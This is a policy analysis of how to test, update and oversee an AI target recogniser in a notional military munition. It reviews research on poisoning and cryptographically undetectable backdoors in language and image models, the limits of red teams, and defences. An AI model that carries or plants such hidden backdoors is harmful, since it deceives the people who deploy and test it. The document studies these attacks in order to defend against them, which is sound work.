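*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large datasets hard to poison. In this joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute,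 the researchers trained the models from scratch on text that included the poisoned documents. For the largest model, these made up roughly 0.00016% of the text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. The backdoor was fairly harmless and made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The result only partly carries over to image recognisers. Researchers demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers years before they did so in large language models, so poisoning can work on images. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether the number of poisoned images an attacker needs also stays roughly constant as an image dataset grows. The munition's training data would also be harder for an outsider to reach, though not for an employee. Almost anyone can publish text that a language model might learn from, while the munition's supplier bought its photographs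 from two data firms.

The study does show that a supplier cannot rule out a backdoor by promising that 99.9% of its data is clean. It also reduces the value of spot checks. Suppose an attacker slipped 250 poisoned images into the recogniser's 400,000, and a government tester examined 1,000 of them at random. The chance of picking at least one poisoned image would be

1 − (1 − 250/400,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 46%

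A tester who came across a poisoned image would still have to notice something wrong with it, and Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which no single image looks suspicious. So a visit could settle whether the data included snow, but it would be a weak check for poisoning. The subcontractor's smaller fine-tuning set is easier to protect. If it has 5,000 images and an attacker still needs 250, one image in 20 is poisoned, and a check of 1,000 would almost certainly include some poisoned images.

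### A proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that better detectors will not find every backdoor. One result covers testers who can only query a model, and another covers testers who have the weights and the training data.

The result about queries uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest trainer adds a hidden check to the model. If part of an input forms a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants; otherwise it behaves exactly as before. For a signature of typical strength, a random input has around a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing the check, so a tester would need about 10³⁹ trials instead of three million. The method works on any model. A tester who can read the network might notice the added check, but still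 could not find an input that triggers it.

The result about weights is stronger but covers fewer models. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights are random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a source with a secret pattern in it. Let h be an honestly trained network, h̃ one with the backdoor, and T any efficient test. Then

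P(T flags h̃) − P(T flags h) ≈ 0

The test flags clean and backdoored networks equally often. An efficient test has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, which includes practically any test that someone could run on a large network.

Because the trainer does everything else honestly, the supplier's records could be complete and its hashes correct, and an auditor who repeated the training from the same random numbers would get the same weights. The customer can prevent such tampering by supplying the random numbers itself. Requiring this would add little to the cost of a contract for a new model, though it helps less if the supplier also chooses the design and the training method.

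The munition's recogniser is a deep network, and training changes nearly all its weights, so the stronger result does not cover it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor of this kind would survive such training. Their work rules out a scanner that is certain to catch every backdoor in every model, but it does not rule out scanners that catch the backdoors attackers actually use.

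*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports that more hopeful reading for backdoors that an attacker plants only through wrong labels. If a model can learn a secret rule from 250 labelled examples, so can a defender who has the weights and 250 examples of the same kind. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the model, so the backdoor would not work. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an integrator is unlikely to have any before the first attack. The argument also does not apply if the attacker changed the weights directly or tampered with the random numbers.

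### Whether the proof survives the results of 2026

The 2022 proof depends on certain calculations being hard. In late 2026, AI systems overturned several beliefs about which calculations are hard, but so far the proof's assumptions have not been overturned.

The result about queries needs only one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have kept the details secret but say the findings do not affect the government's new standards for resisting quantum computers. An attacker could switch to a signature method that still works, because the proof allows essentially any signature method.

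In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that the new algorithm takes time of about

2^(n · log log n / √log n)

for n variables, leaving out constant factors. This is faster than anyone expected but still grows much faster than any fixed power of n. The algorithm also brings no improvement on several other famous hard problems. The 2022 proof did not rely on the hypothesis, and nothing in the refutation implies that one-way functions do not exist.

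One version of the stronger result depends on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest step between points in such a grid seems to be very hard. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the algorithm exploits extra algebraic structure, which designers build into some lattices to make cryptography faster. The backdoor proof relies on general lattices, without that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports no improved attack on unstructured lattices and says that some of the new results strengthen the case for their security. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) agrees, although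 she co-founded a company that sells encryption.

Another version depends on the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of k people who all know one another in a network of n people where all other pairs know each other at random. This seems to be hard if k is much smaller than √n. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that nobody knew a fast method for this range as of September. The evidence includes decades of failed attempts and results suggesting that several restricted families of algorithms can't find the group quickly, though a method outside those families could still work.

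### What limits red teams in practice

For a team that wants to test the munition, getting permission is probably a more immediate problem than cryptography. Commercial software licences often forbid reverse engineering, and the supplier could argue that reading the weights out of sealed software breaks the licence. It might also object to millions of automated queries, since a competitor could use the answers to train a copy. The subcontractor would have to negotiate an exception for testers before it signs the licence, while it can still choose another supplier.

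Who hires the red team also affects how far its findings can be trusted. If the supplier pays, it can keep the weights out of scope, stop the work early and decide which findings to pass on. The integrator also wants the munition to pass. Red teams hired by either company may still do good work and may know the model better than any outsider would. But a finding of "no serious faults" from a team that the seller hired is weak evidence unless the report describes what the team tried.

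Red-team findings may also fail to reach other programs that use the same model. If the Army's munition and an Air Force drone share base weights and the Army's red team finds a backdoor, the Air Force might never hear of it, because the result is classified or the contract treats it as the supplier's secret. The shared store of hazard assessments that Hegseth ordered for counter-drone weapons could hold such findings if the Department widened it to other weapons.

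There is also no agreed point at which a red team has done enough, so in practice it may stop when the money runs out. A method that biologists use to count animals could help. Suppose one team finds 12 faults and another, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults there are, the total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

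Together the teams found 16 faults, so an estimated four remain. The estimate assumes that all faults are about equally easy to find. That may be roughly true of painted patterns and odd camera angles, but it is not true of a backdoor, so a low estimate would not be evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### Limiting the harm from a backdoor that nobody finds

Engineers can try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by continuing to train the recogniser on trusted images in the hope of overwriting it. Some TrojAI teams made triggers much less effective with such methods while keeping most of the model's accuracy. But Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean, citing language models whose hidden behaviour survived safety training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rebuild any network so that ordinary further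 training does not change it at all. The subcontractor would at least have a warning, because its fine-tuning would have no effect.

The munition's computer could also filter its input by adding random noise to several copies of each image, running the recogniser on every copy and averaging the results. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this blocks any trigger that changes the image by much less than the noise does, even if nobody has inspected the weights. More noise blocks larger triggers but also makes the recogniser less accurate. The method would work better against faint changes spread across an image than against a bold mark painted on the roof of a tank.

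A second sensor can help if the trigger does not affect it. Paint that fools a colour camera may do little to hide the heat of an engine. Suppose that a mark fools the colour recogniser half the time and a thermal one a fifth of the time, independently, and that the munition attacks only if both say "tank". A bus with a mark that makes it look like a tank would then come under attack in

0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

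of cases, down from 50% with the colour camera alone. But the enemy may want to hide a tank, and for that it is enough to fool either sensor. The tank would escape in

1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%

of cases, up from 50%. Requiring agreement therefore protects civilians better than it protects the munition's usefulness. It also protects nobody if one supplier trained both recognisers and the same employee tampered with both. Public evidence on how well this works in the field is thin, and SABER's tests on vehicles with several sensors could supply some.

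### What a convincing red-team result would look like

If a red team attacks the recogniser for two weeks and finds no backdoor, officials reading its report can't tell whether the recogniser has none or the team wasn't good enough to find one.

They could find out by testing the team, much as TrojAI tested its detectors. A separate group would train 40 recognisers of the same design on trusted images, plant backdoors in 20 of them, and give the team all 40 along with the real one. If the team caught all 20, the officials could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 86% of backdoors like those. To show a rate of at least 95%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. The planted backdoors should include weak ones and types the team has not seen before. The officials also need to know how many clean models the team flagged, since it could catch every backdoor by flagging every model.

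For altered inputs, the most useful measure is the effort an attack takes. The red team might report that three engineers with query access needed four days to design a pattern, and that the recogniser missed a tank painted with it in 30 of 50 passes filmed with the munition's camera. A commander could use this to judge whether the enemy is likely to do the same. If the recogniser failed only when the team also had the weights, keeping the weights secret would matter more.

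The report should also state who paid for the work, what access the team had and which attacks it did not try. With a sealed recogniser, an honest team would report its results on altered inputs and say that it could not properly test for a backdoor. The Army might accept that gap in the mode where an operator picks each target and could notice that the recogniser has labelled a bus as a tank. It would have much less reason to accept it in the mode where the munition selects targets without an operator.

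## Whether an approval survives a changed, restricted or withdrawn model

Red-team findings and trial results apply to the specific model weights that were tested. If the supplier retrains the notional munition's recogniser a month after three officials approve the weapon, someone has to decide how much of that evidence still applies. An approval can also become useless without any change to the weights, if the supplier prohibits the approved use or the government bans the supplier.

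### What the directive treats as a change

Under the Department of Defense directive on autonomy, a modified weapon needs a new senior review and both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face "substantially differ" from those of the approved version. The difference must be large enough to take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

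The directive does not define "substantially" or name an official who decides whether a change meets that standard. The service that owns the weapon makes the first judgment because it has to submit weapons for review, though it can ask the working group for advice. A service that wants an update quickly has a reason to consider it minor. An initial approval that covers "armoured vehicles" also leaves far more room for later changes than one that covers "tanks", so an integrator has good reason to ask for broad wording at the start.

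This rule applies to modified weapons, so on a literal reading an unchanged munition does not need a new review if the enemy starts hiding its tanks under a new kind of netting. The service must instead monitor for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing, and commanders must use the weapon consistently with its testing and approval. Those duties may reveal the problem, but they do not require the three officials to review the weapon again.

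A separate rule requires testers to check, with automated tools where feasible, that changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing have not degraded its critical safety features. This applies even to weapons exempt from senior review.

### Why the state transition matrix fits retrained models badly

The directive also requires testers to identify any new "operating states" that a software change creates. An operating state is a variable or list of variables that reflects the system's status, and a state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move between states. If DOT&E directs it, each new or revised state gets its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

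A simple matrix for the munition might look like this.

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | Yes |
| Abort | No | No | No | – |

The method works well for hand-written software. If a programmer lets the munition resume its search after an abort, one entry changes from "No" to "Yes", so testers know what to try.

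Retraining the recogniser changes none of these entries. Let s_w(x) be the highest score that a recogniser with weights w gives any permitted class in image x, and let t be the threshold. The munition can move from tracking to attacking for any image in the set

A_w = {x : s_w(x) > t}

New weights can add thousands of pictures of buses to this set while the matrix stays exactly the same.

Engineers could replace each "Yes" and "No" in the matrix with a probability, such as the chance that the munition attacks when the object it is tracking is a bus. The matrix would then show a dangerous rise from 0.1% to 2%, which "Yes" and "No" would miss. But almost every retraining would shift some probability slightly, and a strict tester might demand a new trial of the whole weapon each time.

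A programme office could set limits in advance for when a changed model needs a full retest, for example if the error rate in any listed condition rises by more than half a percentage point. Applying such a limit would require many images, because with 1,000 independent images and a true error rate of 2%, the measured rate can easily be off by 0.9 points. Measuring it to within 0.2 points takes about 19,000 images.

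### Three updates to the munition

The Army might want the munition to attack truck-mounted rocket launchers. The recogniser already has a class for them, so the integrator only has to add one line to the list of permitted targets. But that line changes the target set, so the mode in which the munition picks its own targets would almost certainly need a new senior review unless the first approval already covered launchers. The review would be worthwhile because a truck carrying pipes is easier to mistake for a rocket launcher than for a tank.

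A retrained model with the same task is a harder case. The supplier adds 20,000 pictures of local buses and trains the recogniser again, with the same code, targets and mission. If "algorithm" means the code, nothing has changed. If it means the rule that turns an image into a label, nearly everything may have. Say the error rate falls from 2% to 1% in dry country, where nine-tenths of encounters take place, but rises from 2% to 6% in snow. The overall rate is

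0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

The new model's average performance has improved, but its errors in snow have tripled. A sensible way to apply "substantially differ" would be to compare the model's new behaviour with the evidence behind the approval in each condition. By that test, the approval does not cover the new model in snow, but the service could field it at once if it restricted use to dry country.

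The third update is a silent patch. The supplier fixes a crash in its sealed software by changing how the program shrinks each camera frame, and sends out the new file under the old version number. The network's weights are identical, but it now receives slightly different images of small, distant vehicles. Nobody asks whether the munition needs a new review, because nobody outside the supplier knows about the change.

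A hash check would catch a changed model file if the munition's computer refuses to load any file whose hash differs from that of the tested one. The integrator can also require the supplier, by contract, to announce every change. But if the model runs on the supplier's own servers, the integrator has no file to hash. It can send the same test images every day and compare the outputs, which would reveal a broad change but could easily miss a narrow one.

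### How integrators control updates

The simplest way to preserve an approval is to freeze the model. The integrator stores the exact file that testers approved, along with its settings and the program that runs it, and installs only those. The test evidence then stays valid for the conditions it covers, but the munition also keeps any faults it had when it was approved.

If the integrator does update, it can run the old and new models on a regression test set, a fixed collection of images used to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The images on which the two models differ are the most informative. Out of 10,000 images, the new model might correct 90 of the old one's mistakes and make 60 new ones. Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time, so the new one is probably better overall. But if 50 of the 60 new mistakes are buses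 labelled as tanks, it may be more dangerous to civilians. The set also becomes less useful as developers learn which images it contains, so testers need to add new ones.

The next step is a staged release. The integrator might run the new model alongside the old one on a few reconnaissance drones, without letting it control anything, and have people examine the cases where their outputs differ. This is harder with loitering munitions because most of them stay in crates until their only flight, so they produce much less operational data than a delivery app or a self-driving car.

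Once the weapon is in use, engineers can watch for drift, which here means a growing difference between the conditions in the trials and those in the field. One common measure compares the share of objects in each class during trials, tᵢ, with the share in use, uᵢ:

Σ (uᵢ − tᵢ) · ln(uᵢ / tᵢ)

If the recogniser labelled 10% of objects as tanks in trials and 30% in the field, the index is about 0.27, and engineers often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The index would be the same whether the enemy has brought more tanks or the recogniser is mislabelling more buses as tanks, so someone still has to look at the pictures.

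Rollback means returning to an earlier version when an update goes wrong. It works only if the integrator kept the old model file, the model still suits the current camera, and the licence still permits its use. Rollback also takes time to reach every unit, and a munition already in the air may be impossible to roll back.

### Fast retraining and renewed testing

The directive requires both rapid reprogramming and new tests after changes. Some arithmetic helps to show when these conflict. Assume that one update in five introduces a harmful fault, that tests miss one such fault in ten, and that the next update removes any fault that got through. Each new version then has a 2% chance of carrying an undetected fault. With an update every two weeks, the chance that at least one such fault reaches the field in a year is

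1 − 0.98²⁶ ≈ 41%

compared with about 8% for four updates a year. But each fault lasts two weeks instead of three months, so on average the munition spends 2% of the year with a fault under either schedule. If the faster schedule forces testers to hurry and they miss half the faults, the figure rises to 10%. So frequent updates need not be more dangerous in themselves. The danger comes from thinner testing, or from a fault that survives from one version to the next.

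The Department's latest software guidance, an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026, seems broadly compatible with this. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the instruction encourages using AI to write software faster, but classes AI-written code as "unverified input" that must pass the same reviews and security tests as any other code. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that matter for safety. The Department's organisations must check each AI-enabled capability's performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation.

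These rules suit code better than model weights, which no reviewer can usefully read, so the benchmark rule matters far more for a retrained recogniser. The instruction also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that developers use to generate or test software. That clearly covers a coding assistant, but it is less clear whether it covers the data used to train a recogniser inside the weapon.

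Hegseth's guidance on counter-drone weapons puts more pressure on reviewers, whose delays his September memo had already classed as an operational risk. A corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force in charge (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The new version also drops a sentence about a particular lawyer helping to coordinate "a fielding review". According to a footnote, the edits remove references to that lawyer's post, so the deletion is weak evidence that Hegseth meant to abolish the review.

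Recording delays is reasonable, but reviewers now know that a refusal will go on file, and may feel more pressure to pass an update than to find its flaws. Many counter-drone weapons are also exempt from senior review because they are supervised by an operator and defend bases against equipment. For these weapons, the tests after each change are one of the few remaining checks on a retrained model.

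Engineers can ease the conflict by treating updates differently according to their direction. Raising the threshold or removing a class from the list can only shrink the set of images that the munition will attack, so it needs little testing for civilian safety. A retrained model can get similar treatment if the munition carries the old model too and attacks only when both agree:

A_old ∩ A_new ⊆ A_old

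On any single image, the pair cannot attack an object that the approved model would not have attacked. The Army could therefore field the update within days and finish the full tests later. However, the pair would miss more tanks and need a more powerful onboard computer. The guarantee also covers only single decisions, because a munition that does not attack one object flies on and may encounter another.

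### The dispute between the Department and Anthropic

An integrator that handles every update well can still lose access to the model. The best-documented example is Claude, a family of large language models from Anthropic. Unless another source is named, the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

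US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and defence contractors include it in products they sell to the government. Anthropic's terms for the Department permitted uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a clause allowing itself and its contractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth told Anthropic to agree by 27 February 2026, and it refused the day before. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

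The Department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might limit its operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also argued that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military decisions. In court, the government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without publicity, and that the company could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its moral and policy judgments.

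Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. It also argued that existing law was not written for surveillance by AI. It accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned. Anthropic also said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly.

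The technical evidence before the district court favoured Anthropic. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a new model, which cloud providers and the Department test before use. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

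This evidence largely addresses the fear of a change mid-operation. It is less reassuring about tampering before delivery, because research on backdoors shows that tests can miss carefully hidden behaviour. That risk applies to any supplier, so the case against Anthropic in particular depends on whether the Department had good reason to trust it less than others.

### What the courts decided

The Department had used two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied a law aimed at sabotage by "an adversary". She also wrote that the Department may choose any AI vendor it likes.

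On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the Department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. At the hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

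The judges disagreed about whether a supplier's motive matters. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, which would exclude a company that openly enforces its contract. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that ordinary licence terms could now get a contractor excluded. The majority's reading recognises that a supplier's honesty doesn't help a commander whose software will not do the job, but Henderson's is supported by the fact that the Department can respond to honest restrictions by buying something else.

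On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided on the request yet. Morse predicted on 20 November that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Lin's ruling was still in effect when the panel ruled, so one designation is unlawful and the other stands.

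### What integrators using Claude had to do

In early March the Department's chief information officer ordered its organisations to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days and to write the restriction into all current and future contracts with defence companies. Contractors began reviewing their dependence on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members had no clear guidance on what to do about products that already contained work Claude had helped to produce.

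The legal scope was narrower than Hegseth's public announcement. The law in Lin's case covers national security systems, which include equipment that is "an integral part of a weapon", but exempts equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. If an excluded supplier had provided the munition's recogniser, the law would very probably have covered it, but probably not an accounting program from the same supplier in the integrator's office. A company that took the announcement literally would have stopped using both.

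Contractors also had to follow cases in two courts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Lin suspended the measures in her case on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. Integrators could not safely assume that Claude was allowed, though those with good records could at least find out where they had used it.

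### Planning for the loss of a supplier

Anthropic's customers had a second interruption on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The government cut off access in both episodes, although the dispute in the first began over the supplier's terms. A contract that promises the integrator permanent use of a model gives good protection if the supplier goes bankrupt or changes its mind, but none against a government order.

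How quickly losing access to a model takes effect depends on where the model runs. A product that relies on a model on someone else's servers stops working when access ends. The munition carries its own copy of the recogniser, which would keep working without the supplier unless the software has to check a licence online. But the Army might still have to remove the recogniser, and until then nobody could correct its faults if only the supplier can retrain the model.

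Replacing the recogniser with another company's model would also reopen the approval. The new model would have different training data, weights and mistakes, so the mode in which the munition selects targets would probably need both senior reviews again. If fine-tuning, tests and reviews took nine months, a 180-day removal order would leave the Army without an approved recogniser for about three months. The deputy secretary could waive the reviews but not the tests.

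The integrator can shorten the gap by keeping a second supplier's recogniser ready, running it on the same regression set and including it in the original request for approval. This means paying two suppliers and testing two models, so it makes most sense for weapons the Army could not do without for a few months. Common interfaces like those in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme make it easier for programmers to swap models, but each model still needs its own evidence.

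Usage terms are easier to deal with if the integrator reads them early. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare might well permit the mode in which an operator picks each target but forbid the mode in which the munition selects its own. The maker of the base model may also have its own terms, which the upstream supplier accepted years ago and never mentioned to the integrator. The integrator should get written answers from both the supplier and the base model's maker before it designs the second mode, while it can still choose another model.

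## Who checks the contractor's evidence

Every test result for the notional munition depends on what somebody decides to count as a failure. Suppose the munition attacks the wrong object twice in 300 trials, and four more cases are unclear because smoke hid the target or the video link dropped. If the integrator throws out the unclear cases, the measured error rate is 2 in 296, or 0.7%. If a stricter tester counts them as mistakes, the rate is 6 in 300, or 2%. With a limit of 1%, the munition passes by the integrator's count and fails by the tester's, although nobody has falsified anything.

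### What the law requires of DOT&E

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had jammed in combat in Vietnam. The director answers to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the officials who buy weapons.

A major programme must complete operational testing before it goes into full-rate production. DOT&E has to approve the test plan before the trials begin, and its director later reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the trials, except in jobs they would also do in a war, so an engineer from the integrator could not adjust the recogniser's threshold between flights. DOT&E can delay a programme by rejecting its test plan, but it cannot stop the decision authority from approving production or fielding after an unfavourable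 report.

DOT&E relies on each service's operational test command, which is separate from the service's programme offices, to run the trials. The Department's whole test workforce numbers nearly 10,000, about 80% of them civilians, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (2025). The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, supplies DOT&E with analysts and manages the raw test data. Companies test their own products first, and other contractors provide technical staff.

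DOT&E might never oversee the notional munition. Its airframe is on the middle tier of acquisition, which the office's legal mandate does not explicitly cover, so the director would have to choose to add it to the oversight list.

### What the cuts of May 2025 changed

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by statute. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026. GAO breaks the posts down by area.

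| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first column adds up to only 89. Most of the other 37 posts probably belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. The land team, which would presumably follow an Army munition, recovered least.

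The oversight list also shrank. It held 237 programmes in fiscal 2021, 243 in 2022, 266 in 2023, 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Not every removal was a result of the cuts, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. In other cases DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The remaining staff still have more to do:

265 / 126 ≈ 2.1 programmes per post before the cuts

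173 / 45 ≈ 3.8 programmes per post in January 2026

This is a rough measure, since the posts include administrative staff and leave out military personnel. But action officers, who assess individual programmes, also told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said they had trouble getting test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

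Military Times (2026) reports that the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026. If the director picked them at random, the munition would have about a one-in-seven chance of being included. Its chance is probably lower, because an understaffed office has good reason to put the most expensive weapons first. Action officers also worry that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

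### Does the Department's case hold up?

Hegseth argued that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deliver weapons quickly, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that he would accept more weapons that disappoint if troops got good ones sooner.

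This argument has some support. Hegseth cut 96 posts, only about 1% of the Department's test workforce, and the service commands still run trials. If a service's analysts have already examined the munition's results competently, a second examination in the Pentagon may take time and add little.

Even at $250,000 per post, cutting 96 posts would save $24 million, so most of the $300 million in savings would have to come from contractor support and other spending. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth for the analysis behind the figure. They wrote that the Department had still not justified the reorganisation as of May (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

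GAO's findings are evidence against the claim that the lost work was merely duplication. The reorganisation streamlined some processes but left gaps in expertise, notably in electronic warfare. Action officers told GAO that the cuts increase the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These officers are not neutral, since they lost colleagues and gained work. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a fault, but undocumented faults are hard to count, and a year is a short time for them to come to light.

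GAO partly agrees with the critics of testing about speed. Its December 2025 report describes a test system that reacts to programmes when it should help shape them, and notes that problems discovered in testing have contributed to delays. But if a trial reveals that smoke confuses the munition's recogniser, the trial did not cause the problem, and the delay is long because testers found the problem after the design was settled. GAO therefore wants testers to help write acquisition strategies, which takes more of their time at the start of a programme.

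All 13 of GAO's recommendations were still open in its latest updates, from March 2026. The Department planned to revise its main test policies by the end of 2026 and its acquisition pathway policies by January 2028. The Army and Navy planned to revise their test policies by the end of 2027. Service testers could do much of the early work without DOT&E, but the complaint that testing happens too late is a better argument for involving testers earlier than for removing them.

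A fair comparison would record how many days each programme waited for DOT&E and which serious faults the office found that the service and the contractor had missed. No public count of either seems to exist.

### Whether expertise in testing AI was lost

DOT&E probably lost some expertise in AI testing when its directorates were abolished, but public evidence does not show how much. One of them handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. It probably worked on AI testing and may have produced DOT&E's manual on AI-enabled systems. Military Times does not report how many of its staff specialised in AI, or whether they left or moved to another team. The gaps that action officers specifically mentioned were in electronic warfare.

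Replacing such people takes time. The Department's workforce report listed 17 specialist credentials for testers in July 2025, but only one, on statistical test methods, was fully available. A tester with that credential could work out how many flights the munition needs, but might not know how to check whether the training and test images overlap. DOT&E told GAO in 2026 that it was analysing its workforce and workload. That analysis could answer the question if it included the number of AI specialists before and after the cuts.

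### The removal of public test reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2026), a watchdog group. These unclassified reports described how weapons had performed in tests and which faults remained. Babel, citing a Bloomberg report, says the director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal because other countries might use AI to find weaknesses in American weapons. The reports moved to a network that requires a military access card.

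The Department called the removal a "proactive measure" for operational security. The concern is reasonable in principle, because software can combine hundreds of harmless-looking details about a weapon into a useful picture of its weaknesses. But the files were still reachable at their old addresses on 17 August, and POGO has published copies, so the removal does little to protect information already released. The law also allows DOT&E to put sensitive findings in a classified report, provided it also gives Congress an unclassified version. Another statute requires the Department to post reports to Congress on a public website. POGO concludes that the removal appears to break the law.

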